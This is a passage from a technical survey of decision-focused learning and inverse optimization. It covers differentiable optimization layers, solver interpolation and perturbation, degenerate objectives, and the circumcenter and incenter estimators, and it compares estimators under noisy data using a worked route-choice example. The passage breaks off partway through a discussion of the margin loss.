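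Recent work has concentrated on reducing the computation needed to call a solver throughout training. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses the multipliers of the constraints to guide training with fewer solver calls, and reports decisions of competitive quality. *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues, 2026) breaks a large problem into smaller ones that can be solved in parallel. On knapsack and portfolio benchmarks with up to eight times as many variables as usual, this method consistently beat standard decision-focused methods. These gains make decision-focused training practical for larger problems, but beating other decision-focused methods does not show that such training beats fitting a flexible model by least squares. Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) still cautions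 that better predictions do not, in general, lead to better decisions.

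## 2017 onward: differentiating through the optimization problem

SPO+ replaces decision regret with a convex bound that is easier to minimize. A differentiable optimization layer is more general. This part of a neural network outputs the solution of an optimization problem and passes gradients back through it, so any smooth loss computed from the solution can train the network. For example, a network might read a satellite image, predict a cost for each cell of the map, and find the lowest-cost path with a shortest-path layer. The loss would then compare that path with the one a driver took.

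Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to every weight. An optimization layer must therefore supply the derivative of the solution x with respect to the objective vector θ.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, derived this derivative for quadratic programmes. With inequality constraints only, the forward problem is

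minimize ½x·Qx + θ·x subject to aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ for every i.

Give each constraint a multiplier πᵢ ≥ 0. At the solution,

Qx + θ = Σ πᵢaᵢ and πᵢ(aᵢ·x − bᵢ) = 0 for every i.

There is usually no formula for x, but these conditions must still hold after a small change dθ in the objective. Differentiating them gives

Q dx + dθ = Σ aᵢ dπᵢ,

πᵢ(aᵢ·dx) + (aᵢ·x − bᵢ)dπᵢ = 0 for every i.

The equations are linear in the unknown changes dx and dπ. If they have exactly one solution, then by the implicit function theorem x is locally a smooth function of θ, and dx gives its derivative. If a constraint has slack, its multiplier is zero and stays zero. If it is binding with a positive multiplier, then aᵢ·dx = 0, so the solution can only move along it.

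Take the triangle with corners A = (4,0), B = (2,1) and C = (0,4), and add 0.1‖x‖² to the cost. At θ = (1,3) the solution is (2.8, 0.6), a mixture of 40% A and 60% B. The only binding constraint is x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4, so the equations are

0.2dx₁ + dθ₁ = dπ, 0.2dx₂ + dθ₂ = 2dπ, dx₁ + 2dx₂ = 0.

They give dx₁ = −4dθ₁ + 2dθ₂ and dx₂ = 2dθ₁ − dθ₂. If the traveller took B and the loss is the squared distance from B, the loss is 0.8 and its gradient with respect to θ is (−8, 4). Gradient descent therefore raises the weight on delay and lowers the weight on toll, which moves the solution toward B.

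Amos and Kolter solve the transposed system once, with the gradient of the loss on the right-hand side, which gives the gradients for θ, Q and all the constraints together. This is faster than solving the equations once for each weight. Their solver has already factorized nearly the same matrix to find x, so the backward pass takes almost no extra time. The forward pass is slower, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 dimensions. For a batch of 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints each, their solver took 0.18 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on a CPU.

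The constraints also receive gradients, so a layer can learn rules as well as preferences. Amos and Kolter trained one on 9,000 small Sudoku puzzles and their solutions, without giving it the rules. It learned most of the rules within three passes through the data and did well on 1,000 new puzzles, whereas a ten-layer convolutional network mostly memorized the training set.

### General convex programmes

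*Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to most convex problems that modelling software can express. The layer rewrites the problem as a conic programme, solves it, and translates the solution back. The first and last steps are linear apart from constants, so their derivatives are fixed matrices. The layer differentiates the solving step by applying the implicit function theorem to the conic programme's optimality conditions.

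Users no longer have to rewrite their problems by hand, and the added generality slows the layer only a little. On dense quadratic programmes it was about as fast as Amos and Kolter's layer, and on a sparse one with 1,024 variables it was roughly five times faster.

The derivation assumes that the linear system has a unique solution. When it does not, the software returns a least-squares solution, so users get a number even at points where the derivative does not exist.

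Agrawal and colleagues note that the exponential formula of the maximum entropy model is itself a layer of this kind, with a closed-form solution.

### Why linear and discrete problems give no useful gradient

Without the quadratic term, two constraints bind at B, so dx must be perpendicular to both (1,2) and (3,2), which is possible only if dx = 0. The solution stays at B for every ratio θ₂/θ₁ strictly between 2/3 and 2, and the same argument applies at A and C. As the ratio rises, the solution jumps from C to B and then to A, and its squared distance from B changes from 13 to 0 and then to 5. The gradient of this squared distance is zero except at the two jumps, where it does not exist.

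Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) point out in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* that when a problem has finitely many possible decisions, the derivative of the solution with respect to the problem's parameters is zero almost everywhere. The SPO loss has the same problem. Every fix replaces the solution or the loss with something smoother, which introduces some bias.

### Adding a quadratic or barrier term

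The quadratic term in the example lets the solution move along the edge between A and B. It can also hide an error in the weights, as in Li and colleagues' estimator. A gradient step of size 0.02 changes the weights from (1, 3) to (1.16, 2.92). With these weights the layer returns exactly B and training stops, but without the quadratic term A still has the lower objective value, 4.64 against 5.24.

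The quadratic term also leaves some flat regions. At θ = (1,4), the layer returns A, where two constraints bind, so the gradient is zero although the prediction is wrong. A larger term would help but would add more bias.

A barrier term subtracts a small multiple of the logarithm of each constraint's slack from the cost. Since the logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero, the solution stays strictly inside the feasible set and changes whenever θ does. If the multiple is 1/t and there are m constraints, the solution of a linear programme costs at most m/t more than the best decision. For the triangle, t = 30 keeps this error within 0.1. As t grows, the error shrinks, but so does the gradient for most values of θ.

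### Interpolating the solver

Vlastelica and colleagues leave the solver unchanged and alter only the backward pass. Suppose the solver returns x(θ), and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that decision. The method then

1. calls the solver again with the weights θ′ = θ + sg, where s is a chosen positive number;
2. returns [x(θ′) − x(θ)]/s as the gradient with respect to θ.

The second call raises the penalty on the features that increase the loss and checks whether the decision changes. At θ = (1,3) the solver returns A, and with squared distance from B as the loss, g = (4,−2). With s = 0.25, θ′ is (2, 2.5), the solver returns B, and the gradient is (−8, 4). With s = 0.05 the solver returns A again and the gradient is zero. With s = 0.8 the solver skips B and returns C, and the gradient is (−5, 5).

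Vlastelica and colleagues proved that this is the exact gradient of a continuous function that interpolates between the steps of the loss, once the loss is replaced with its linear approximation at the current decision. A larger s makes the slopes cover more of the space of weights but moves them further from the true jumps. Values of 10 to 20 worked well in their experiments, and they suggest choosing s so that θ and sg have similar sizes.

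In one test, a network had to find the lowest-cost path between opposite corners of maps from the computer game Warcraft II. It trained on 10,000 maps labeled with their optimal paths but not with terrain costs. On new maps, 96.0% of its paths were optimal at 12 × 12 cells and 94.0% at 30 × 30. A standard image network without a solver achieved 23.0% and 0.0%. The comparison shows that including a solver helps, but not whether interpolation is the best way to train with one.

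### Adding noise to the objective

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, replace the solution with its average under random noise:

x_ε(θ) = E[x(θ + εZ)].

Here Z is random, for example with independent normal entries, and ε sets the amount of noise. Small changes in θ now change how often each decision is optimal, so the average of x(θ + εZ) changes smoothly. For normal noise, the average's matrix of derivatives is the expected value of x(θ + εZ)Zᵀ/ε, which a program can estimate by running an unmodified solver with random samples of Z. If each option has its own Gumbel noise instead, the frequencies with which the options are optimal follow the logit model.

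With ε = 1 and θ = (1,3), A wins about 67% of the time, B 30% and C 3%. The average decision costs about 4.5 under θ, compared with 4 for A. Berthet and colleagues prove that this excess is at most proportional to ε. Reducing the noise therefore reduces the bias, but at ε = 0.1, B wins only about four times in a million draws, so nearly every sample gives the same decision and no information about which way to adjust θ.

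A Fenchel-Young loss avoids the matrix of derivatives because its gradient, x̂ − x_ε(θ), depends only on the average decision, which a single noisy solver call estimates without bias. It is also convex in θ, unlike the squared distance between x_ε(θ) and x̂. This loss did better than the interpolation method on most of the 21 data sets that required ranking labels. Because the two methods also used different losses, the comparison can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the convexity.

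### Deep inverse optimization

Tan, Delong and Terekhov (2018), in *Deep Inverse Optimization*, applied these ideas to recovering objectives. They solved the forward problem with a barrier method and backpropagated through the solver's steps, which is called unrolling. Unrolling requires no new derivation for each problem, but the computer has to store the intermediate steps. In practice, most of the gradient came from the last ten steps.

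Tan and colleagues generated 50 linear programmes in each of six sizes, with 2 or 10 variables and 4 to 80 constraints. Given one optimal decision, their method recovered a cost vector with an error below 0.0001 in every case. It could also learn the costs and constraints together, with a median error below 0.0001. These results are somewhat less impressive than they look, because the team ran 20 settings on every problem and kept the best, and a closed-form solution already existed for learning the costs alone.

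A harder task was to learn from 20 decisions the six weights that determined how costs and constraints varied with an observed condition. With 10 variables, the method reduced the error, but usually not to zero, because of local minima or slow convergence.

Two years later the same researchers returned to this task. Tan, Terekhov and Delong (2020), in *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions*, required every observed decision to be feasible under the learned constraints. Without this requirement, an infeasible decision can have the same cost as the predicted one and so appear to fit perfectly. They compared three ways to compute gradients:

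- backpropagating through the solver;
- differentiating the optimality conditions;
- using a closed formula for the difference in cost between the observed and predicted decisions.

The formula doesn't require the derivative of the solution. The gradient with respect to the costs is x̂ − x(θ), as for the suboptimality loss, and the multipliers give the gradients with respect to the constraints.

The three gradient methods reached zero training error on 60% to 75% of 100 problems, each with 10 variables, 80 constraints, six unknown weights and 20 observations. COBYLA, a general method that uses no gradients, succeeded on 25%, and random search failed. The gradient methods performed similarly to one another, so differentiating through the solver had no clear advantage over the formula.

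Zero training error did not guarantee good predictions. In one example, the learned programme reproduced both training decisions exactly but made large errors under other conditions. Decisions jump as conditions change, and many programmes can fit the same observed points but differ in where the jumps occur. Tan and colleagues left noisy data for later work.

### A convex problem instead of a layer

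Mishra, Raj and Vaswani (2024), in *From Inverse Optimization to Feasibility to ERM*, avoid differentiating the solution when the constraints are known and only the costs depend on context. Each observed decision has a cone of cost vectors that would make it optimal, and they look for a model whose predicted cost vector lies in the right cone for every observation. For a linear model this is a convex feasibility problem, and a simple algorithm can alternate between two projections, moving each prediction to the nearest point of its cone and then refitting the model to those points.

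The second reduction turns this into empirical risk minimization, the standard machine learning task of minimizing average loss over the training data. The loss is half the squared distance from the prediction to its cone, and the gradient is the prediction minus its projection. The projection of (1,3) onto B's cone is the least-squares answer found earlier, (1.4, 2.8), so the loss is 0.1 and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.2). The loss is smooth and convex in the prediction, although the forward problem is linear. Like the suboptimality loss, it is zero when the prediction is the zero vector, so the model must exclude that prediction.

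### Cost, local minima and assumptions

We can now compare the methods on the traveller who took B, starting from two poor candidates. The directions of the gradients are comparable, but their sizes are not, because the losses differ.

| Method | Loss | Work per observation | Gradient at (1,3) | Gradient at (1,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | squared distance | one solver call | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
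| Quadratic term, 0.1‖x‖² | squared distance | one quadratic programme and one linear system | (−8, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Interpolation, s = 0.25 | squared distance | two solver calls | (−8, 4) | (−8, 4) |
| Noise, ε = 1 | Fenchel-Young | one or more solver calls | (−1.29, 0.59) | (−1.62, 0.81) |
| Projection onto the cone | half squared distance to the cone | one quadratic programme | (−0.4, 0.2) | (−0.8, 0.4) |
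| Exact solver | suboptimality | one solver call | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) |

The first and last rows use the same solver and the same decision but different losses. The squared distance depends on θ only through the decision, while the suboptimality loss also contains θ directly. So when the aim is to fit observed decisions and the constraints are known, one solver call with a convex loss gives a usable direction for updating θ without differentiating the solution.

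Convexity also rules out local minima if the predicted costs are linear in the model's weights. If a deep network predicts the costs, local minima are possible, but the loss adds no difficulty of its own. Optimization layers don't guarantee this even in small problems. Amos and Kolter trained one to remove noise from signals. From a random start, its test error was 53.3. When they started it from a standard denoising method, the same layer reached 14.4, so training from the random start had missed a much better solution.

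Differentiating the optimality conditions or projecting onto a cone requires an explicit list of constraints. As Sakaue and colleagues point out, the suboptimality loss requires only a way to find the best decision, even if the feasible set consists of separate pieces. Interpolation and noise also require only this, and they work even when the loss depends on something computed from the decision, such as the output of a later part of the network. A layer that differentiates the optimality conditions is most useful when the constraints themselves are unknown, as in Sudoku.

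In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the suboptimality loss, with known constraints, to learn how planners at the chemical company Dow weigh competing goals. The forward problem has yes-or-no variables for which product to make in each period, so its solutions jump as the weights change. The fitted weights showed that the planners mainly avoid inventory shortages and keep production cycles a regular length. Interviews supported this result, though a planner had helped write the list of possible goals.

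## Objectives that fit everything, and the remedies from 2000 to 2026

An objective can make every observed decision optimal and still give no reason for choosing it. Such degenerate objectives take four forms:

- The zero objective gives every decision a value of zero.
- A constant objective has nonzero weights or rewards, but they add up to the same total for every decision. A reward of 1/3 for every state-action pair is an example.
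- A tied objective ranks some decisions below the observed one and others level with it. At θ = (1,2), route B costs 4, but so does A, and only C is worse.
- An objective can put its weight on a feature that does not vary. If all three routes use the same amount of fuel, a traveller who seems to care only about fuel has no reason to prefer B.

In a linear forward problem, the observed decision is the only optimal one exactly when θ lies strictly inside the cone of rationalizing objectives. On the edge of the cone, at least one other decision ties with it. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) conclude from this in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* that if the best decision is unique, the cone has an interior, so many directions of θ fit the data equally well. Even if the traveller chose B from the same three routes every day for a year, the ratio could still be anywhere from 2/3 to 2. Ahmadi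 and colleagues therefore estimate the decision and report the whole cone. Most other researchers pick one objective from it, depending on their assumptions.

### Normalizing the weights

Fixing the length of θ rules out θ = 0 but no other degenerate objective. The tied weights (1,2) and a weight of 1 on fuel alone are both still allowed after rescaling. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore also require the features to vary over the feasible set.

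Fixing the weight vector's length at 1 also complicates the computation, because the vectors of that length do not form a convex set. One remedy is to set the largest absolute weight to 1 instead and solve a separate problem for each weight and sign, which would mean four problems for the traveller's two weights.

If the observer fixes the delay weight at 1, one linear programme is enough, but this assumes that delay matters and that less of it is better. Restricting the weights to the simplex, where they are nonnegative and add up to 1, similarly assumes the sign of every weight. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which this restriction appears to remove all ambiguity. The feasible set is x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁, and the observed decision is (0,0). The rationalizing objectives are the nonnegative combinations of (1,0) and (1,−1), but only (1,0) lies on the simplex. This objective is degenerate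 because every feasible decision with x₁ = 0 ties with the observed one.

The normalization also affects any later averaging. With the delay weight fixed at 1, the toll weight can be anything from 2/3 to 2, and the midpoint gives a toll-to-delay ratio of 1.33. The midpoint gives a ratio of 1 with the toll weight fixed at 1, and 1.14 on the simplex.

### Why normalization does not remove shaping

Normalization fixes the scale of a reward by picking one point on each ray from the origin, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential-based shaping, which changes a reward in other directions and can produce many rewards of the same length. In the two-state process, for example, shaping turned a reward for being in state 2 into one for taking action b. Each reward has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so both satisfy every common normalization. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and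 Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* stresses that such ambiguity can remain however much data the observer has.

Normalization is also not enough on road networks, which have the same ambiguity. Suppose two roads lead from home to a junction and a third leads from there to the office. The costs (1, 1, −1) have a largest absolute value of 1, but every trip costs zero. *An Inverse Optimization Approach to Measuring Clinical Pathway Concordance* (2019) addresses this problem in a cancer care network, where paths are sequences of consultations, scans and treatments. Besides the normalization, it requires the costs of the links into each node to have the same total as the costs of the links out. For the three roads, this leaves only (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), so one of the two roads from home must have a lower cost than the other.

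*STARC* (2023), a method for measuring how much two reward functions differ, also treats the two ambiguities separately. It first replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all shaped variants, and only then fixes the scale. One way to standardize is to choose a policy, compute its values V, and replace r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − V(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′).

If the chosen policy always takes action a in state 1, both rewards in the two-state process become the one that is nonzero only for b. This makes them easy to compare but does not show which one the expert had. The two original rewards lead to different policies once the effects of the actions change.

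### Circumcenter and incenter

Earlier methods used a margin, an entropy term or a prior to select one objective from the cone. Two more recent proposals are to use the middle of the cone instead, with different definitions of the middle.

The circumcenter, which Besbes and colleagues introduced to inverse optimization, is the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any rationalizing objective. The incenter of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues is the direction that maximizes the smallest angle to the edge of the cone. With two attributes, the cone is a wedge and both definitions give the line that bisects it. For the traveller, this line points along (1, 1.13), about 15 degrees from each edge.

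Besbes and colleagues chose the circumcenter to limit decision regret on any future problem. When the true weights have length 1 and no two available decisions are more than one unit apart, a candidate at an angle α of less than 90 degrees to the true weights has a regret of at most sin α. The worst case is a choice between two decisions that tie under the candidate, so their difference is at right angles to it, and that differ in value as much as possible under the true weights. The circumcenter minimizes the largest possible α. For the traveller, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.26, compared with 0.32 for (1,1) and 0.50 for either edge of the wedge.

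The circumcenter is therefore robust to the worst true weights that fit the data. The incenter is robust to errors in the data, which move the edges of the cone because each edge comes from comparing an observed decision with a rival. This robustness depends on how one measures errors, because the incenter allows for errors in proportion to the distance between two decisions. At (1, 1.13), B stays ahead of A until an error shifts their relative position by 0.57, and ahead of C until the shift reaches 0.93. A margin of 1 for every rival gives (1,1), where both limits are 0.71. If errors are about the same size for every route, (1,1) is the safer choice.

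With three attributes, the circumcenter and the incenter can differ. Suppose the third attribute is walking, and past choices show only that its weight is at least zero and at most half of each of the other two weights. The circumcenter is then (1, 1, 0), which lies on the edge of the cone and gives walking no weight, so two routes that differ only in walking distance would tie. The incenter, (1, 1, 0.24), avoids this tie, and its worst-case regret is only slightly higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.71.

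A centre on the edge is especially harmful when the observer learns one decision at a time. Besbes and colleagues proved that using the current circumcenter in every round can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the walking example, let the true weights be (2,2,1)/3, and offer the traveller a route with one more unit of walking but 0.01 less each of delay and toll. This route is better under the circumcenter's weights but about 0.32 worse under the true ones. The traveller's refusal rules out only a sliver of the cone, and the new circumcenter lies on the new edge, so an adversary can offer a similar route again. Besbes and colleagues fix this by enclosing the cone in a slightly larger one with an elliptical cross-section, whose centre stays away from the edge, so that regret grows only logarithmically.

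The incenter is also much easier to compute. Finding the circumcenter requires knowing which rationalizing objective is furthest from a candidate, which Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues proved is NP-hard in general. Finding the incenter only requires checking each inequality. If the cone has an interior, this becomes a convex problem of finding the shortest θ that makes every alternative worse than the observed decision by at least the Euclidean distance between them.

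Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven methods on simulated consumers who chose among six products subject to four constraints, with up to 100 observed choices and no noise. The incenter, the elliptical incenter and the elliptical circumcenter clearly did best, whether judged by the weights, the decisions or the cost of the decisions. The ordinary circumcenter did worse. The experiment took 98 seconds with the incenter, 915 with the elliptical incenter, 1,323 with the circumcenter and 1,345 with the elliptical circumcenter. Picking any objective that rationalized the choices took 69 seconds. The result does not contradict the theory of Besbes and colleagues, because the circumcenter's guarantee is for the worst case and the test measured average performance on random problems.

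The table shows what each remedy recovers from the traveller's single choice of B:

| Remedy | Assumption | Toll weight ÷ delay weight | Is B the only best route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | none about direction | 0.67 to 2 | not at the ends |
| Delay weight fixed at 1 | delay matters, and less is better | 0.67 to 2 | not at the ends |
| Simplex | less of every attribute is better | 0.67 to 2 | not at the ends |
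| Prior (1,3), nearest in L1 distance | the prior is nearly right | 2 | no, A ties |
| Margin of 1 | every rival should trail by the same amount | 1 | yes |
| Entropy, with an L1 penalty of 0.1 | choices follow the logit model | 1.06 | yes |
| Incenter | rivals should trail in proportion to their distance | 1.13 | yes |
| Circumcenter | the true weights may be the worst that fit | 1.13 | yes |

These differences can change a recommendation. Suppose a new route saves one unit of toll but adds 1.05 units of delay. An observer who used a margin of 1 would advise against the route, and one who used the incenter would recommend it, although both saw the same decision.

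### Averaging over every reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask how to choose a policy for a new environment when many rewards explain the expert's behaviour in the old one. Many existing methods pick any reward that fits, which works only if it resembles the true one. A worst-case method, such as the circumcenter, minimizes the largest possible loss, but can be too cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimize the average loss over the rewards that fit. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, the best policy on average is optimal for the average reward, or centroid.

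The average depends on which rewards count equally. A common choice is to draw every reward uniformly from a fixed interval, but this favours some policies over others. In the example of the three routes, if both weights are uniform between 0 and 1, B is optimal with probability 42%, C with 33% and A with 25%. Averaging over the weights that make B optimal gives a ratio of 1.10. Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by limiting the policies' values and the loss from deviating from the best action, instead of the rewards themselves. Every policy that picks one action per state then counts equally in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

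With this prior, if the expert is optimal, the centroid in every state the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all others, up to a scale factor. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the centroid is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. Planning with either centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward, provided the assumed model of the expert is right.

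In a new environment, a policy optimized for the centroid mostly repeats the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with the directions of the arrow actions reversed. The resulting policies tended to replay the demonstrated actions, much like a policy built to imitate the expert's visit frequencies. In the two-state process, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for action b and 1 for being in state 2. If the effects of the actions are swapped, the best policy under this reward takes b forever and stays in state 1, even if the expert only wanted to reach state 2. Without outside information, averaging over the feasible reward set therefore loses much of the advantage of learning a reward instead of copying a policy.

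Kim and colleagues add outside information, a baseline policy known to be worse than the demonstrators. From the feasible reward set, they select a reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators' average return and the baseline's. This excludes constant rewards, for which the gap is zero. But in the two-state process, with a baseline that picks a and b equally often, a reward given only for b and a reward given only in state 2 produce the same gap, so the baseline does not resolve the ambiguity from shaping. They also propose requiring actions not taken by any demonstrator to be worse by a margin, and adding known differences in performance between demonstrators as constraints.

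### Ties and the d/T bounds

When the feasible set varies from one decision to the next, new observations can keep shrinking the cone. For noiseless data, Fatemi and colleagues show that the probability that the fitted objective fails on the next decision is at most of order d/T, for d unknown weights and T past decisions. Their proof treats each decision as a random constraint on θ. At most d of these constraints determine the selected θ, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. If T + 1 decisions are put in random order, the θ fitted to the first T can fail on the last one only if that decision is among the d that would determine θ for the full set. The probability of this is at most d/(T + 1).

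This guarantee ensures only that the expert's action is among the optimal ones, and there may be many. In an example by Fatemi and colleagues, an action is a point (a₁, a₂) in a square with sides from −1 to 1, and the context s is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expert maximizes a₁ + (2s − 1)a₂, which corresponds to θ = (1, −1, 2) for the features (a₁, a₂, s·a₂). The expert chooses (1, −1) when s = 0 and (1, 1) when s = 1. The objective with θ = (1, 0, 0) depends only on a₁, so every point with a₁ = 1 is optimal. These points include the expert's action in both contexts, so this objective never fails by the first measure. But a learner who always breaks the tie with a₂ = −1 chooses wrongly when s = 1, which is half the time, and each mistake lowers the true objective by 2.

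More data would not help, because a tie does not violate any of the constraints. The stronger guarantee, that the learner's best action is unique and matches the expert's, requires an estimator that avoids ties. Fatemi and colleagues use the incenter, whose constraints require the expert's action to score strictly better than every alternative. The same counting argument applies to these stricter constraints, so the rate is still d/T. This method requires the cone to have an interior, which it always does if the expert has finitely many options and a unique best one in each context. In the example, (1,0,0) violates the stricter constraints, while (2, −2, 6) satisfies them and selects the expert's action in both contexts.

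No method can improve on the d/T rate by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 unknown weights, errors fell roughly as 1/T, and the incenter made the fewest. When contexts arrive at random, using the incenter in every round gives a total regret that grows only as d log T, whereas the same approach fails for the circumcenter against an adversary. These guarantees cover new decisions from the same distribution of contexts. They do not imply that θ is close to its true value, or that it will lead to good decisions when that distribution changes.

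## Noise, and which losses recover the truth, 2007 to 2026

The d/T guarantees assume an expert who never errs. When choices are noisy, more data make an estimate more stable, but it may settle on the wrong value. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, distinguish two kinds of statistical consistency. An estimator has estimation consistency if it approaches the true weights θ as data grow, and risk consistency if its predictions of observed decisions become as accurate as the model allows.

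Consistency for θ generally implies consistency for decisions, but the reverse is false. Every ratio θ2/θ1 strictly between 2/3 and 2 selects route B, so a method can keep recommending the right route without approaching the true weights. To recover θ, the observer needs situations in which wrong weights would lead to different decisions.

### Noise in the decision or in the objective

Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, distinguish two sources of noise. In the first, the decision maker solves the forward problem correctly, but something such as measurement error disturbs the result. A trip on B = (2,1) might then appear in the records as (2.3, 0.8), which no mixture of routes can produce. In the second, the objective itself varies. A traveller in a hurry might have weights (3,1) for a day and take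 C. Every record is then a real route. The random shocks in the economists' logit model are noise of this second kind.

The two kinds of noise have different averages, so some losses work under one kind but not the other. If measurement errors average to zero, the average record of a traveller who always takes B is B itself. If the traveller sometimes takes A or C instead, the average lies strictly inside the triangle of routes.

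### Estimators that settle on the wrong value

Aswani and colleagues proved that the estimators that minimize violations of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions or of a variational inequality can be inconsistent even when the model is right. In their counterexample, the decision maker picks x between 0 and 10 to minimize

x² − (θ + u)x,

where the observer knows u but not θ. The true θ is 10, and u is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The best decision is 5 when u = 0 and 10 when u = 20. Each record is off by 1, upward or downward with equal probability, so the observer sees 4 or 6 in the first case and 9 or 11 in the second.

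With unlimited data, the variational-inequality estimate tends to 9.84 and the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker estimate to 6.59. The errors come from the cases with u = 20, which contain no information about θ because the upper limit of 10 is optimal for every θ the observer considers. For a record of 9, the slope of the cost implies a saving of 2 + θ from moving to 10, so a lower θ seems to fit better. The record of 11 does not offset this, because the estimator counts any negative violation as zero. Without the record of 9, the variational-inequality estimate would be exactly 10.

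Aswani and colleagues explain the failure by saying that these methods measure the wrong error: noise disturbs the decisions, while the methods measure suboptimality. That explanation is too broad for this example. The plain suboptimality loss, averaged over the four records, is

¼[(4 − θ/2)² + (6 − θ/2)² + (1 + θ) + (1 − θ)],

which is smallest at θ = 10. The last two terms, from the records of 9 and 11, cancel. If the observer replaces negative losses with zero, as some methods do for infeasible records, the term 1 − θ disappears and the estimate falls to 9.

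The errors cancel in the same way for any linear cost. If the errors in the decisions have mean zero, the average of θ·x̂ equals θ times the true decision, so the expected suboptimality loss is the same as without noise, and no θ has a lower expected loss than the true one. The observer still has to exclude θ = 0 and needs varied problems to narrow down the direction of θ. A small loss also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Li and colleagues say it is unknown whether minimizing the average suboptimality loss controls the error in decisions.

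### The price of a consistent estimator

Aswani and colleagues estimate θ by minimizing the squared distance between each observed decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under θ. They proved that this recovers θ if the errors have mean zero and are independent of the circumstances, if different weights lead to different decisions often enough, and if ties between optimal decisions have probability zero. The condition on ties is essential because every feasible decision is optimal at θ = 0, so the distance from any feasible observed decision is zero.

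They tested a version of this estimator on two problems with one unknown parameter. The table shows the average error in θ over 100 repetitions:

| Method | Linear cost, 10 records | Linear cost, 1,000 records | Quadratic cost, 10 records | Quadratic cost, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.26 | 0.0009 | 0.46 | 0.006 |
| Karush-Kuhn-Tucker violation | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
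| Variational inequality | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The older methods do worse on the linear problem because nearly all of its solutions lie on the boundary of the feasible set, where the bias arises. Consistency matters less when data are scarce. In another test, where the model had the wrong curvature, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker method predicted better than the squared-distance method with 10 records and worse with 1,000.

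The main drawback is that minimizing the squared distance is NP-hard. Aswani and colleagues search a grid of candidate values, which they consider practical for at most four or five parameters. A grid from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has 201 points for one parameter and about 3 × 10¹¹ for five.

For larger problems, they first smooth the data by replacing each decision with a weighted average of decisions made in similar circumstances. They then minimize the suboptimality of the smoothed decisions, which is a convex problem. The smoothing becomes accurate slowly. With one variable describing the circumstances, the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−1/18) for n records, so halving it takes about 260,000 times as much data. The proof also requires a strictly convex cost. When Li and colleagues tried the method on a linear problem, its regret rose from 0.06 with 100 records to 0.11 with 1,000.

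### The suboptimality loss when the traveller's choices vary

Now let the traveller's true weights be (1,1) and let choices follow the logit model, so that B is chosen on 57.6% of trips and A and C on 21.2% each. The average trip has a delay of 2.00 and a toll of 1.42. The expected suboptimality loss of a candidate θ is therefore

2.00θ1 + 1.42θ2 − (cost of the cheapest route under θ).

With the delay weight fixed at 1, the results are:

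| θ | Average cost of trips | Cost of cheapest route | Expected suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| (1, 2/3) | 2.95 | 2.67 | 0.28 |
| (1, 1) | 3.42 | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| (1, 2) | 4.85 | 4.00 | 0.85 |

The loss is smallest at θ2 = 2/3, where B and C tie, and is 50% higher at the true weights. Compared with always taking B, the traveller's choices add an average of 0.42 units of toll and no delay. Lowering the toll weight therefore reduces the loss until B and C tie. Below that point the loss rises, because choosing B now counts as a mistake.

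If the toll weight is fixed at 1 instead, the loss is 0.42 for every θ1 from 0.5 to 1.5, so it does not distinguish between any of the ratios that make B optimal. The normalization should be only a matter of convenience, but here it determines whether the observer gets a wrong answer or no answer.

With a single set of routes, the typical outcome is a tie. The expected loss consists of straight segments that meet where two routes tie, so its lowest point is normally at one of these ties. Observing more trips only makes the observer more certain of the tie.

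This result is compatible with the guarantee that Sakaue and colleagues prove for imperfect choices in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*. They bound how much the expected suboptimality loss of the learned weights can exceed that of the true weights, and this bound shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The weights (1, 2/3) satisfy any such bound because their loss is lower than that of the true weights. They also measure regret against the decision maker's actual choices, because no method can be guaranteed to match optimal choices that never appear in the data.

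### When the zero vector wins the margin loss

Adding a margin stops the suboptimality loss from favouring small weights, but only when one decision dominates. Suppose travellers take route B on 45% of trips and routes A and C on 27.5% each. The structured hinge loss has a margin of 1 against every alternative route, and the weights are s(1,1), with s between 0 and 1. The objective is then 3s for B and 4s for A and C.

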